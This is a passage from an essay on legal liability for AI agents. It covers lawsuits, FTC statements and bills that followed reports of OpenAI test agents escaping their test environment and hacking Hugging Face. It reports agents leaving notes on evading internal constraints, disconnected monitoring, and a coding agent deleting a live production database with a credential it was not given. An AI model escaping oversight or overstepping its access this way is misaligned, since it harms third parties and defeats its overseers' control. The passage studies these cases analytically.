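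But the word "rogue" does not always help the company. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the same attack also used the word, and argued that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. On this view, the agents are like an ox that has gored before, and their record makes the owner's position worse.

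Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They described an agent that "escaped" and went on to hack, but they blamed OpenAI for having "unleashed" it without reasonable controls. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs: an agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees had sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several fast tests at once.

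The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it showed that it could do so safely.

Two of them, from Florida and Alabama, had asked a court weeks earlier to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least reduce it. The two positions are compatible, because George McGee was at the wheel of the Tesla and had taken his eyes off the road, whereas no customer or driver had any part in running OpenAI's agents.

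### Was the attack foreseeable?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta argues that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. He says that during testing it still deliberately removed safeguards that it puts on its public models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

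This last allegation is probably Bonta's best evidence, if he can prove it. General warnings about AI cyberattacks show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but it would have known from signs of an actual escape that this particular test environment was failing. McGee's 23 lockouts played the same part in the case against Tesla.

OpenAI has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents matter for foreseeability only if many of them came before the attack, and Bonta gives no dates for them when he introduces the figure.

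He also argues that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", which is compatible with his claim that the attack was foreseeable. Someone who knows that their dog bites cannot predict whom it will bite next, but can foresee that it will bite someone. Likewise, OpenAI did not need to predict that the target would be Hugging Face, as long as it could foresee that agents with strong hacking skills and few safeguards might get out and attack somebody. This is also a good answer to Matthias, who thought that the unpredictability of learning machines made it unjust to blame their makers. Someone who cannot predict what a machine will do may still know that it is unsafe without close supervision.

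OpenAI responded to the lawsuit without blaming its agents. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying "misaligned model activity".

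Pusateri's claim that other companies share the problem has some support. In the same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. This is a reason to sue more companies, but it doesn't justify dropping the case against OpenAI. If every lab had recognised the danger before July, the attack was also easier to foresee.

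### Old laws for a new defendant

Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that endangers the public. The caption of his complaint does not list AB 316, as one would expect, because nobody can sue under that Act. It only removes a defence, so it would matter if OpenAI told the court that its agents had acted autonomously. Even then, OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the Act covers harm "to the plaintiff" and that the plaintiff is the People of California, not Hugging Face.

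California also has an AI safety law, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the state had to rely on older laws. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, contrasts this with the state's treatment of Waymo. In November, after a series of traffic violations, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways with immediate effect. OpenAI's tests are not subject to that kind of oversight, so Bonta has to persuade a judge.

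He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face counted, they would owe $88 million. A court might well count misleading statements instead.

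None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own lawsuit. Deodands were similar in that the victim's family had no right to them. But Bonta can openly accuse OpenAI of carelessness, whereas the Queen's Bench quashed deodands when juries made such accusations.

### Ferguson's warning and two bills in Congress

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also objected to treating AI tools as actors. In September 2026 he warned companies that human operators, not the tools, are responsible for "rogue" AI, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026).

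"Operators" could mean either the company that runs an agent or the employee watching it, and blaming the employee could create another moral crumple zone. Ferguson presumably meant companies. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan takes the agency's position to be that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do.

Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what its customers might do with it stretched the agency's powers and could discourage innovation. His dissent is consistent with his warning about agents, because a fake review needs a customer who decides to deceive people, and that customer can be blamed, whereas no customer asked OpenAI's agents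 to attack Hugging Face.

Criminal law suits such cases less well. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is awkward for the Trump administration, which has argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

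Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill the gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, may be narrower than Lopez suggests. Stanciuc says it would make developers liable only if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers strictly liable for harm. The table shows how these rules would treat a developer whose agent hacked a stranger's computers without being told to.

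| Rule | The developer was careless | The developer took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal hacking law | Probably not guilty, for lack of intent | Not guilty |
| Negligence law with AB 316 | Liable, and cannot plead that the agent acted autonomously | Not liable |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, on Stanciuc's account | Liable | Apparently not liable |
| Trahan's draft bill | Liable | Liable |

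Only Trahan's draft would help someone harmed by a careful developer's AI. Several senators have also called for both the makers and the users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability for users could burden people who have much less control over a system than its developer, unless it covered only those who misused the system.

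### The agent that confessed

OpenAI both built its agents and ran them. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved, as in an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, the agent was working on a test version of PocketOS's system when it had a problem with a credential. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it used another credential from an unrelated file to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

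The agent later wrote a confession. An employee's confession can be valuable because the employee may remember why they acted and usually has something to lose by admitting it. A language model has no job to lose, and it can write a convincing apology even if it misidentifies what led to the deletion. It is better to check the agent's account against the logs.

Even an accurate confession would leave out most of what a court would need to know. Somebody had left a credential in a file the agent could read. Somebody had also decided that the credential could delete live data and that the agent could use it without a person's approval. PocketOS, Cursor and the cloud provider may each have had a part in those decisions, and Anthropic had trained the model. At Savigny, the judge questioned Jehan Bailly, not his sow, and a court examining the deletion should likewise question the people at these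 companies.

Suppose a car rental business sued all four companies in California over lost bookings. Even with the agent's confession, none of them could argue in defense that the agent had caused the loss autonomously. But PocketOS could try to use the confession against Cursor and Anthropic, as evidence that the agent had ignored its instructions. Anthropic could answer that PocketOS should have kept the credential where the agent couldn't reach it. AB 316 allows both arguments because each is about another company's fault.

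### When a surprise is a fair excuse

It can be fair to reduce a company's fault because its system did something unforeseen. If a company tested its agent thoroughly, limited its access and monitored it, and the agent still caused harm in a way no expert had thought of, it is hard to say what the company did wrong. Calling it negligent would also weaken the incentive to be careful, because careful and careless companies would get the same verdict. California's legislators accepted this when they kept foreseeability as a defence.

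Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that juries may be less forgiving and treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards. Such conduct is some evidence of weak safeguards, but jurors could easily give it too much weight. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have weak safeguards, and that their agents escape in 5 per cent of years, compared with 0.5 per cent for other companies. If a juror knows only that a company's agents have escaped, the chance that its safeguards were weak rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, which is 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.005). The juror would therefore have good reason to look closely at the safeguards before deciding whether they were weak.

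Another drawback of relying on what a company knew is that a company that studies the dangers of its models and publishes the results gives its opponents evidence that it could have foreseen an accident. Bonta cites OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks and, according to Boone, its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The problem was much harsher under the *Établissements de Saint Louis*, where an owner who admitted knowing of his animal's vice could be hanged. Keeping quiet has risks too, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about its incidents. But courts should be careful not to treat honest research as an admission of guilt.

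The excuse is also weaker now. Before July 2026, a small developer might reasonably have thought it unlikely that hundreds of its agents would attack another company, but no developer testing similar agents can easily claim that after so much publicity.

The law can make a developer compensate the victim even if the developer has a good excuse. Hugging Face had less control over OpenAI's agents than OpenAI did, and it gained nothing from the test. Suppose each test of this kind has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $2 million of damage to a stranger, even with every reasonable precaution. The average damage is $20 a test, so a developer should not run a test that is worth only $10 to it. Under negligence law the developer will run it anyway, because it has taken reasonable care and doesn't have to pay for the damage. Strict liability would make the developer pay, so it would not run the test.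 Trahan's approach therefore discourages tests that aren't worth their risk, which no ban on blaming the AI can do, and it doesn't require anyone to call a careful developer blameworthy.

Strict liability makes less sense for the accountant in Fresno, because she cannot retrain the agent or see how it behaves for thousands of other customers. The developer can do both, and can spread the cost of a rare accident over everyone who buys the product.
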